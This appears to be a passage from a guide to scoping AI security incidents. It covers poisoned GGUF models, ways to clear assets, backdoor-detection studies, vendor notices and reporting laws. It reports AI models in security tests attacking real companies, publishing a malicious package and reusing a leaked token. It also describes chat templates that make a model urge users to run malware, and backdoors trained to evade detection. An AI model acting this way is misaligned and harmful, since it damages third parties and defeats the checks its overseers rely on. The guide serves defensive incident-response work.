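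A team that can only send questions to a model can check whether it was derived from another model by comparing their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80–90% of all derived models, and 90–95% of the models it identified as derived really were.

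Those rates would produce a less reliable list in a large registry where few models are related. Suppose a company has 1,000 models with no recorded parent, and 20 of them came from the affected model. A test that finds 85% of derived models would find 17 and miss 3. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 980 (a rate invented for illustration), it would add about 10 false matches, so more than a third of the list would be wrong. A positive result is a good reason to mark a model as exposed and look for further evidence, but a model that tests negative remains unknown, because the three missed models would also have tested negative.

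### One model name, several files

Even when a model's parent is known, the model's name may not identify the file on a particular machine. In a harmless case recorded in a change log on Hugging Face, a developer removed one compressed copy of a model called Janus-27B, and the same download command then fetched a 17 GB file instead of a 12 GB one. Two users who ran that command a week apart could get different files and have no reason to suspect it.

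In November 2026, Düzgün reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious GGUF models. People or automated systems had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. Despite the report's title, the number of victims is unknown, because one person may download a file repeatedly and many may never have run the harmful part.

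An account called Mir2k published two of the models, each with a Windows program hidden in the file that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Loading the model does not start the program. On 26 November, the account rewrote both models' chat templates, the short scripts that format a conversation as input text for a model. The altered template makes the model output a request for the user to run a command that starts the hidden program.

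ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) adds that the account replaced each template twice that day. Each name therefore covered at least three versions. Another account, timdedid, published the other three models, which target AI agents.

| Version | Hidden program | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k models before the first change on 26 November | Yes | None from loading or chatting with the model |
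| Mir2k models after the templates changed | Yes | The model asks the user to run a command that starts the program |
| timdedid models | No | An agent with access to a command line may download and run a script |

All of these files are affected, but the machines that held them need different treatment. For an early Mir2k download, responders can concentrate on confirming that nothing ever started the hidden program. For a later one, they also have to find out whether the user ran the command and, if so, treat every password on the machine as exposed. For the timdedid models, the treatment depends on how someone used them, because the same file could do nothing in a chat window but compromise a computer when it ran an agent.

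A download date of 26 November does not show which version of Mir2k a user has. To find out, responders should compare the file's digest with that of each version in the repository's history. They should not rely on a clean antivirus result, because Düzgün found that antivirus engines do not detect the program in its compressed form, which one of the two models used. Comparing the models' weights with a parent's would not help either, because the attack was in the other parts of the file. For the same reason, Düzgün's scanning tool can rebuild a clean file with exactly the same weights.

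The same file can also appear under several names. According to ThreatRoundup, the three timdedid models were identical, and another copy was available through Ollama, a program for downloading and running models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed on 29 November that the Ollama copy's digest matched that of a file in Düzgün's report, although the names differed. By then Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but the Ollama copy was still available. Anyone who had already downloaded one of the models also still had the file.

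## Deciding whether an asset is affected, exposed, unknown or cleared

Tracing gives responders a list of datasets, models and systems that a compromise could have reached, and they then have to give each one a status. Clearing an asset should take stronger evidence than giving it any other status, because a poisoned model that is wrongly cleared stays in service with an assurance that it is safe, whereas wrongly listing a sound model as exposed wastes some time on checks.

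### The evidence for each status

A single reliable record can show that an asset is affected, but evidence that clears an asset has to cover the whole exposure window, come from a source the intruder could not alter, and rule out the effect in question. The table below covers alteration and misuse but not copying, which needs different evidence.

| Asset | Affected | Exposed | Unknown | Cleared |
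|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Records differ from a trusted copy and nobody authorised the change | A stolen credential could write to it | No digest or copy from before the window | The digest matches an earlier record, and a complete log shows no temporary change |
| Model file | The file differs from the released version, or a planted trigger works | It comes from altered data or an affected parent | No digest or training-run record | The digest matches, and the team has cleared everything that went into the model |
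| Pipeline | A log shows a job or build step that nobody authorised | The intruder could edit its files or settings | The logs have expired | Code and settings match a reviewed version, and complete logs show only authorised jobs |
| Endpoint | It served an altered model or obeyed the intruder | It loads an exposed model or runs on an exposed machine | No record of which files it loaded | Digests logged at each load match cleared files, and its settings did not change |
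| Connected tool | Its own log shows an action that nobody authorised | An agent that read hostile text could call it | It keeps no record of calls | Its code is unchanged, and every logged call matches a legitimate request |

A model file must meet two conditions to be cleared because a digest can detect only changes made after training. In the 15-asset example, the digest of model M2 may match the one the company recorded when training finished. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since, but M2 still learned from the altered dataset D1.

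### What digests, comparisons and rebuilds prove

A matching digest proves that a file has the same contents as when someone recorded the earlier digest. It doesn't prove that the contents were sound at that time, so the earlier digest has to predate the exposure window.

LiteLLM computed the digests in its list of safe releases after the March attack, so the digests alone couldn't show that those releases were safe. LiteLLM cleared them by comparing them with source code. It says it checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, but its list of PyPI files starts at 1.81.3. Someone who installed 1.80.0 from PyPI therefore has a general assurance but no listed digest to compare with their copy.

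Comparing a package with its source code shows whether the package contains anything that the source does not. This would have exposed the March versions, whose malicious code was never in LiteLLM's repository. It does not prove that the source is sound, and attackers can sometimes put code in the repository too. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that one dependency pointed to a change stored in TanStack's own repository but outside the project's normal history. Responders should therefore compare a package with a version of the source that the maintainers reviewed, not just any version in the repository. Model weights have no readable source, so this method cannot clear them.

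A rebuild that produces an identical file proves that the recorded inputs and process lead to that file, so if the inputs are clean, the file is too. Rebuilding works well for processed datasets, because a team can often rerun the same filtering script on the original data. It rarely works for trained models, because training is expensive and small differences between machines can change the weights. A rebuild can also fail to match for harmless reasons, as Liu and Tsai's work on compressed models showed, and the file's status then stays the same.

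### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that a file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer controlled a particular key or identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign a model. The training job presents its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, so users can still check who signed the model after the certificate expires. Sigstore describes trustworthy records of the training process as a future step.

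A signature does not show that the signer's pipeline was sound. After the March attack, LiteLLM began work on signing its releases. Dholakia and Jaff hoped this would protect users against stolen publishing credentials, altered files in a registry, and version labels moved after release. The October attacker bypassed this protection by making LiteLLM's own pipeline build and sign the malicious version.

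The TanStack attackers similarly took an identity token from the memory of a build machine and used it to sign through Sigstore, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The resulting build records were indistinguishable from real ones. The security firm StepSecurity told Infosecurity Magazine that such a record confirms which pipeline made a file, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". SLSA places more of the blame on the build platform, which did not isolate its jobs as strictly as the security level named in the records requires. A responder who relies on a signed build record should therefore also check whether the platform met that level.

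Signing a stored model file doesn't protect the answers a server returns, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Someone could replace the model after the signature check but before the server loads it.

Signatures can still help responders find problems. The transparency log lists what each identity has signed, so a team can check it for signatures that none of its members recognise.

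### What logs and indicator searches prove

With a complete access log, responders can prove that only the people and programs it lists read or changed an asset through the logged routes. Showing that the log is complete is harder. Responders can make a harmless read and write by every available route, such as the web console, a program and the server itself, and check that each one appears in the log. This tests only the current settings, so they also need the history of the logging settings for the exposure window. Some cloud storage services charge for each request, so responders can also compare the bill with the log. If the bill for May shows 90,000 requests and the log has 60,000, they cannot use the log to clear any asset.

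The search itself can fail too, as LiteLLM's build-log scripts did when they treated unreadable logs as empty ones.

Searching for known indicators and finding none is the weakest of these methods, because it proves only that certain traces are not in the places someone searched. Indicator lists also grow during an investigation. LiteLLM added a second web domain to its list on 26 March, two days after the attack, so a company that had searched its network records on 25 March needed to search them again. An indicator search can change an asset's status to affected, but it cannot clear one without other evidence.

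### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a team tests M2 with 3,000 independent prompts and every answer is acceptable. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is just under 0.1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that M2 fails on at most about 1 in 1,000 prompts like these.

This holds only if the tests are independent. If the team made its 3,000 prompts by rewording 60 originals, the prompts may provide little more evidence than 60 independent tests, for which the upper bound is about 5%.

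A larger problem is that an attacker chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. If a phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in 10 million, the chance that 3,000 ordinary prompts include it is about 0.03%. M2 could respond as the attacker intended whenever a prompt contains that phrase and still pass the test.

Letting a model generate text freely is not a reliable way to find a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

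Testers can also run a model in a loop, for example by feeding its answers back to it as new prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) found that this self-feeding method exposed a trigger in 2.16% of iterations on backdoored models and produced a false trigger in 0.17% of iterations on clean ones. If these rates applied evenly to every model, a tester would need about 140 iterations for a 95% chance of finding a backdoor, and by then about 21% of clean models would have given a false alarm. A second method, which keeps using the same prompt, had no false alarms in 1,200 iterations on clean models but found triggers in only 0.83% of iterations on backdoored ones.

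Responders who have found the altered records are in a better position, because they can test phrases from them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of about 800 backdoored models and tested a similar approach. They took about 24,000 random tokens (words or parts of words), added the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three methods that had to construct a trigger from scratch never recovered it.

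Some of the failures occurred because the model had barely learned the backdoor, and others because the model misbehaved too easily. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens could each make it call a harmful message safe. The team investigating M2 should therefore run the same phrases on M1, which it has cleared, to see which results are unusual. If a phrase from the altered records triggers the misbehavior only in M2, M2 is affected. If none does, M2 is still exposed, because the team may not have found every altered record.

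### Current methods for detecting hidden behaviour

Specialised methods do better than ordinary testing, at least on the backdoors that their developers have tried. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

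1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the text it produces under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It scores each string by how it changes the model's internal attention and how predictable the answers become.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

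The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed answer, and 5 of 6 that make a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the 95% upper bound). The scanner's first step may fail when the trigger is a theme rather than a fixed phrase, but the evidence for this is one relevant sample from the Harry Potter model, in an experiment that did not run the whole scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed answers and recommends using it with other defences.

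Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two methods from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-answer models. Both detected fewer backdoors than their original papers reported. On one group of six small models, BAIT found 43% and ICLScan found none, compared with 67% for the scanner. A team should therefore expect any method's detection rate on its own models to be lower than the published one.

Other researchers look for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model with its base model and several clean fine-tuned versions to find tokens to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. The method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. An early version wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models, and a corrected version flagged none.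 However, an attacker who knew about the method could train the model to evade detection, and the backdoor still worked every time.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed answers | Model files | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights of the suspect, its base and several clean versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models after correction |
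| Self-feeding loop | Prompts and answers | 2.16% of iterations | 0.17% of iterations |
| Same-prompt loop | Prompts and answers | 0.83% of iterations | 0 of 1,200 iterations |

Weight comparison seems to become less reliable as models grow. Khilar cites earlier work in which a detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an audit of saved checkpoints, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.721 for its best method, which learned from known backdoored models. The three rival methods scored between 0.44 and 0.57.

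Researchers have also tried getting models to describe their own hidden behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. The adapter identified the attack in 7 of 9 models trained to answer harmful requests in code, which attackers could do covertly. A follow-up, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), applied the same method to eight other fine-tuned models, and the share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%. If a model with the adapter reports no hidden behaviour, that is therefore poor evidence that the model is clean.

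Automated investigators have similar limits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. It was allowed ten guesses per run, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses.

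A positive result needs checking too. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on hidden backdoors from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that models develop from ordinary training data and that behave much like planted ones. Responders who find a working trigger should try it on the parent model and look for it in the training data before blaming the intruder. The trigger is a reason to withdraw the model whether or not the intruder planted it.

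Reese and colleagues also warn that defenders cannot be certain a model is clean after trying to remove a backdoor from it. A repaired M2 should therefore stay listed as exposed. The company can replace it with a new model trained on a verified copy of D1, and use its records to clear the new model.

### Theft and copying

Copying leaves a file unchanged, so digests, signatures, rebuilds and behavioural tests cannot detect theft. Responders have to look for evidence that the data was transferred.

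**Transfer volumes** set an upper limit on how much data could have left. A model with 13 billion parameters is about 26 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 6.5 GB if compressed to half a byte per parameter. If the server sent out only 2 GB during the whole exposure window, neither version left by that route. Theft is harder to detect on a busy server. If the server normally sends 40 GB a day, a thief could take the 26 GB over 20 days and raise the daily total by only about 3%. Volumes are also of little use for small assets, such as an adapter or a customer list, which may be only a few megabytes.

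Network measurements can miss some copies. If the intruder copies a file from the company's cloud storage to another account with the same provider, the data may never cross the company's own network.

**Access logs** can show which account read a file, when, and how many bytes it received. Some cloud services log individual reads only if the customer has turned that setting on. A read by the intruder's account is enough to list the file as affected, even without proof that the file was copied out of the organization's systems. Reads by a legitimate training job are harder to judge, because an intruder who controlled the job could have used its access. The team can compare the number of reads with the number the job needed. If a job that reads D1 once per run read it twice on 6 May, the second read needs an explanation.

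A log of file reads does not record an intruder copying weights from the memory of a running server. If an intruder had administrator access to a server, every model the server loaded during that time is exposed to theft, even if the file log is complete and accurate. Hardware that protects model weights and data in use could make this kind of theft harder. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked such protection fourth among all AI security priorities.

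**Storage records** can reveal copies made without an ordinary download. Responders should look for new snapshots and backups, changes to sharing permissions, and large temporary archives. An intruder who shares a snapshot with an outside account can copy its contents from there, and the original file's log may not record it.

To rule out that a file was copied, the team needs either a complete record of every route by which data could have left, or a transfer limit smaller than any useful version of the file. If only the read log is missing, the team can use D2's digest to clear it of alteration, but whether it was copied remains unknown. The company may then have to plan in case it must notify the people whose records are in D2.

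### Acting on an unknown

Some assets will still be unknown when someone has to decide whether to keep them running. In the 15-asset example, endpoint E5 serves a compressed copy of M4, and nobody knows what data went into M4. Suppose withdrawing E5 would cost $40,000, and leaving it in service would cost $2 million if it is compromised. If the chance that E5 is compromised is *p*, the expected loss from leaving it in service is *p* × $2 million. Withdrawing E5 is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 2%, where that loss exceeds $40,000.

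The calculation assumes that withdrawal prevents all the harm. If half of the $2 million loss has already happened and nobody can undo it, withdrawal saves at most $1 million, and the threshold rises to 4%.

Any estimate of the probability is difficult to defend, because few organisations have investigated enough similar incidents to know how often an unrecorded model turns out to be poisoned. A manager who wants to keep E5 running can say 1% with little risk of being proved wrong. The loss is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from $500,000 to $8 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 8% down to 0.5%.

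A clean scan does not settle whether a model has a backdoor. Suppose the team starts with a 10% chance that M4 has one, and a scanner finds nothing. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for backdoors that produce a fixed answer, and raises no false alarms, the chance falls to about 1.3% and E5 can stay. If it detects only half, the chance is still about 5% and E5 should go. The team cannot know which detection rate applies because it doesn't know what kind of backdoor it is looking for.

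The threshold is still useful because it shows that the team would need evidence that the chance is below 2% to justify keeping E5. If the company trained most of its models on data from the compromised bucket, probably nobody has that evidence.

For most assets, a team can use simple rules, agreed before an incident, based on what the system can do. The rules below are a matter of judgement, and an organisation should adjust them to its own risks.

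| What the unknown model can do | Action while its status is unknown |
|---|---|
| Draft text that a person checks before use | Keep it running and tell the people who check its work |
| Answer customers directly | Switch to an older, cleared version if there is one; otherwise restrict or withdraw it |
| Run code, spend money or open private records | Remove those permissions immediately, and withdraw it if it cannot work without them |

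Rules like these need no estimate of probability, and two people applying them to the same model should reach the same decision. They can be too cautious for a model that is very expensive to replace, in which case the cost calculation is also worth doing.

Each unknown asset also needs a deadline. For M4, the team might spend three days looking for the old job log, then treat M4 as exposed if it finds nothing. Without a deadline, the team could keep a doubtful model in service indefinitely by calling it "unknown".

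If the model stays in service, the team can monitor it for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.992 for detecting such inputs in one of its tests on language models. Even with a detector this good, a false-alarm rate of 1% on 100,000 prompts a day would give staff about 1,000 harmless prompts to review daily. To reduce this work, the team could monitor only requests that lead to a payment or open private records, where a missed trigger would do the most damage.

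## When other organisations hold the evidence

An asset's status often stays unknown because another organisation holds the record that would settle it. A company may rent its model from one firm, store its documents with a second and connect its agent to tools run by several more. Each of these firms sees only part of an incident.

| Organisation | What it can usually see | What others should ask it for |
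|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which model version answered each request, and with which key | Version changes during the exposure window, and every request made with a stolen key |
| Cloud host | Sign-ins, file access, transfers and snapshots | Access logs, and any copies made to outside accounts |
| Data supplier | The origin and version of each delivery | Digests of past deliveries, and a list of altered records |
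| Tool vendor | Its own releases, and the tokens it stores for customers | Malicious versions, and each use of the customer's tokens |
| Testing contractor | The settings and network traffic of its test environment | When the environment was faulty, and which tests ran in it |
| Customer using the AI system | Its prompts, its agents' actions and its build logs | Times and request identifiers for anything suspicious |

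Responders should first ask a supplier to preserve its records, because the supplier's systems may automatically delete them while lawyers discuss who can see them. The request should give account names, request identifiers and times in UTC so the supplier can find the right entries.

The customer should also ask how the supplier reached its conclusions. A supplier could say "We found no evidence that your account was affected" after searching complete logs or without searching any. It may refuse to share raw logs that contain other customers' data, but it can still say which logs it searched and for what period. If the supplier does not answer, the customer can use its own records to list the data and keys it gave the supplier, which is the most the supplier could have lost.

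### CloudSEK's list of exposed companies

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK published a list of organisations that the March attack on LiteLLM and related tools might have reached. CloudSEK says its intelligence sources supplied the records. In *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, paddo (2026) explains that the records came from the attackers' collection of stolen data, not from download logs or victims' reports. When the malicious code failed to send stolen data to the attackers, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there.

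CloudSEK linked the material to more than 2,500 companies. It describes them as "potentially exposed" and reserves "confirmed compromise" for cases where someone has verified that the malicious code ran, or that attackers stole data or gained access. A "high confidence" label means that the records match the company well, not that the attack succeeded. CloudSEK departs from this wording at the start of its own report, where it promises details of "all the impacted victims". SC Media also used "impacted" in its headline, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), while ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* pointed out that exposure did not prove compromise.

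CloudSEK's report lists 39 organisations, with the number of "secrets" and "runs" for each. Four of them are listed with no secrets, including Volkswagen, which has 2,242 runs, so a listed company should ask for the record behind its entry. Any of its credentials in that record are affected, even if nobody has used them, because someone copied them. Until the company has seen the record, it should treat every credential the build could read as exposed and replace it.

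CloudSEK's other headline figure, about 434,000, is less clear. CloudSEK says it is the number of build pipelines potentially exposed, but paddo found that other accounts describe it as a number of files, and could not reconcile the two.

The 434,000 figure most likely counts runs, meaning single executions of a pipeline. That would be about 174 runs for each of the 2,500 companies, which is plausible given that the 39 named organisations have a median of 119 and a mean of 428. If each run produced one file of stolen data, that would also explain why some accounts refer to files. This is an inference, because CloudSEK does not define the term. The difference matters to a company such as Orange, which has 5,642 runs. It has far fewer sets of credentials to replace if those runs came from a few busy pipelines than if they came from thousands.

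A company that is not on the list may still have been affected. The list covers only the stolen material that CloudSEK obtained and could match to a name. It counts automated builds, so it may omit infected laptops like the one on which an engineer first noticed the attack.

A company on the list may never have used LiteLLM, because the records also cover malicious versions of Trivy and of KICS, another security scanner. The 40-minute exposure period that CloudSEK repeats for LiteLLM is far too short.

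An organisation's claim that it has replaced stolen keys also needs checking. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack. Some still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

### Three AI companies and one testing contractor

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. All three had used the same contractor, Irregular. Its test environments were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

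| Company and model | What the model did | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Credentials, and a database with several hundred rows of production data |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI for about an hour | 15 systems that ran it, and further systems at a security company |
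| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | A company's internet-facing application |
| OpenAI, model not named | Attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target | The site's data and operating credentials |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | The company's internal infrastructure |

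The Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's July statement and omit the fourth incident, which the company found later. OpenAI (2026) described its case on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own case the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the shared name. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model had made unauthorised changes to the other company's infrastructure.

These statements do not show how many organisations the models attacked. The table lists five incidents, but three involved a real company with the same name as a fictional one. If Irregular gave all three customers the same exercise, the three models may have attacked the same company, which would make the total three organisations instead of five. None of the statements names the victim. Irregular could find out by comparing its test scenarios.

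The count also depends on what Anthropic meant by an affected organisation. Anthropic counted the three whose systems a model entered. The malicious package ran on 15 systems, and Anthropic identifies only one of them, a security company's scanner. The other 14 also ran the attacker's code, so they belong on a list of affected assets even if nothing further happened to them.

The contractor passed information about the fault from one customer to another. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the separate intrusion at Hugging Face, and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the attacks, which had begun in April. They had little reason to search their logs until Anthropic, a company they might never have dealt with, contacted them.

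When customers share a supplier, investigators should start from the supplier's fault rather than the first incident noticed. Every test that ran while the environment was connected to the internet could have been affected, whichever company ordered it. Each AI company can search its models' transcripts, which could be checked against Irregular's network logs, but only the victims' logs can show everything that changed. A victim notified by one AI company should also ask Irregular whether other models reached its systems, because removing one model's changes may leave another's in place.

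Investigators still need to keep unrelated incidents apart. EDRM (2026) warns against treating that summer's disclosures as one escape repeated several times, because containment failed in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had deliberately given models internet access in its own tests. It found 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public. OpenAI's transcripts could show the model using the token, but investigators would need the other lab's records to find out how it became public.

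Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that by 7 August Irregular had said there were no "current open issues". This suggests that Irregular had fixed the environment, but not that it had found every victim. Three days earlier, OpenAI had said that Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no impact beyond the affected site's own data.

### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

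In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through software from outside vendors. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity.

| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
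|---|---|---|
| What did the agents reach? | Pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems |
| How long did it take? | Less than 12 hours | Days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
| How much data did they access? | The minimum needed for the research | Cathedral did not disclose all its testing |
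| How serious was it? | A warning to every US company | Cathedral overstated the national security implications |

Some of these answers are compatible. According to Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Cathedral gave up on Anthropic's own software and turned to a product that Anthropic used. The 12 hours could cover only the successful attempt, and Slack messages about models might have been in a system that Anthropic classes as IT.

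Anthropic said the agents never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. It did not explain publicly how it had ruled these out, so outsiders cannot verify the claim. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, but that statement covers only its own systems. The vendors' other customers could not check theirs, because neither Anthropic nor the vendors had disclosed which vendors or flaws were involved.

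More about the incident's scope became public in November. 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고*, report that the exposed data included names, email addresses, account identifiers, subscription tiers, and usage and spending figures for about 100 South Korean business accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 October | Cathedral gains access |
| 10 October | Anthropic discovers the intrusion and cuts off access |
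| 26 October | Cathedral's findings become public |
| 31 October | Anthropic reports the leak to South Korea's privacy regulator |
| 7 November | Anthropic tells business customers that account information leaked |

Anthropic's October exclusions could still be correct, because account details are not conversations. But a customer who read that the intruder had not reached its conversations could easily have concluded that the incident involved none of its data. A better notice would have listed account information as affected or still under review.

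Both sides' accounts and the regulator's involvement leave little doubt that Cathedral entered business systems and reached some customer details. The full extent is less certain, and the Korean regulator said that establishing it would need further investigation. Cathedral confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data, but an outsider cannot verify this. Vendor logs showing every record the agents opened would be better evidence than either side's summary.

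### What a useful vendor notice contains

A customer should be able to use a vendor's notice to search its own systems. The examples below are for an invented document-search tool.

| Element | Too vague to use | Specific enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | "Recent releases" | Versions 4.2.0 and 4.2.1, with the digest of each file |
| Times | "Briefly on 3 November" | Available from 09:12 to 13:40 UTC; stolen tokens worked until 18:05 |
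| Indicators | "Suspicious activity" | Two network addresses, a file name and the account that the intruder created |
| Exclusions | "Most customers are unaffected" | Private-registry customers are unaffected, because complete logs show that neither version reached that registry |
| Change history | "Updated 5 November" | 5 November: end time changed from 11:30 to 13:40 after a check of the registry's logs |

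Customers need the first end time to search for installations and the second to search for misuse of tokens. CloudSEK recommends that notices also list the kinds of credentials the attacker could have read, so customers know what to replace. A vendor that is still investigating should say which systems it has not yet checked.

A notice that tells customers they are unaffected needs to explain why, because they may stop searching once they read it, as some Drift customers could have done after the first notices. Customers can check a reason such as "the private registry never received these versions" against their own download records.

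Anthropic's July statement about its tests does fairly well against this list. It names the released models, describes each attack, gives the dates of its review and records a later correction. It also explains that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to customer data. However, it does not name the malicious package or give its release date, so the owner of an automated scanner could not use it to check whether the scanner was one of the 15 systems. Anthropic gave the indicators to PyPI.

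Vendors sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. A public description of an unpatched flaw can help other attackers, and naming a victim can harm it further. In these cases, the vendor can send the indicators privately to customers who need them and say publicly that it has done so. Waiting for the investigation to finish is harder to justify, because stolen keys may still work in the meantime.

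### Legal deadlines for reporting scope

An organisation may have to report an incident to the authorities before its suppliers have answered its questions. The reporting duties in five of the six laws below apply in December 2026, and those in the sixth, New York's RAISE Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. Each law covers only certain organisations and incidents.

| Law | Who reports | First deadline | What the report says about scope |
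|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach | Kinds and approximate numbers of people and records |
| NIS2 (EU, through national laws) | Essential and important organisations, including many cloud hosts | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification | Severity, impact and any available indicators |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Affected business processes and infrastructure, in the second report |
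| AI Act (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information about the serious incident and possible corrective measures |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, a plain description and why the incident qualifies |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |

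The GDPR applies most widely, because it covers any organisation within its scope that holds personal data. Both altering and copying records count as breaches, so a poisoned dataset of customer records may be reportable even if nobody stole it. An organisation does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. A supplier that processes data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and European regulators generally treat the customer as aware from that point. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours, but a team that plans for 72 will meet either limit.

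The AI Act's reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. A separate reporting duty covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The separate duty should therefore have little practical effect before those dates.

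SB 53 covers a narrow set of security incidents. It covers theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights only if this results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It would not normally cover a stolen customer list or a poisoned support model, although the GDPR might apply to either.

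None of these laws expects a complete list of affected assets by the first deadline, and most provide for later corrections.

| Law | How the organisation updates its report |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Supplies missing information in phases, without further undue delay |
| NIS2 | Gives updates on request, and a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification |
| DORA | Sends a second report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the latest update |
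| AI Act code of practice | Sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| SB 53 | May file an amended report |

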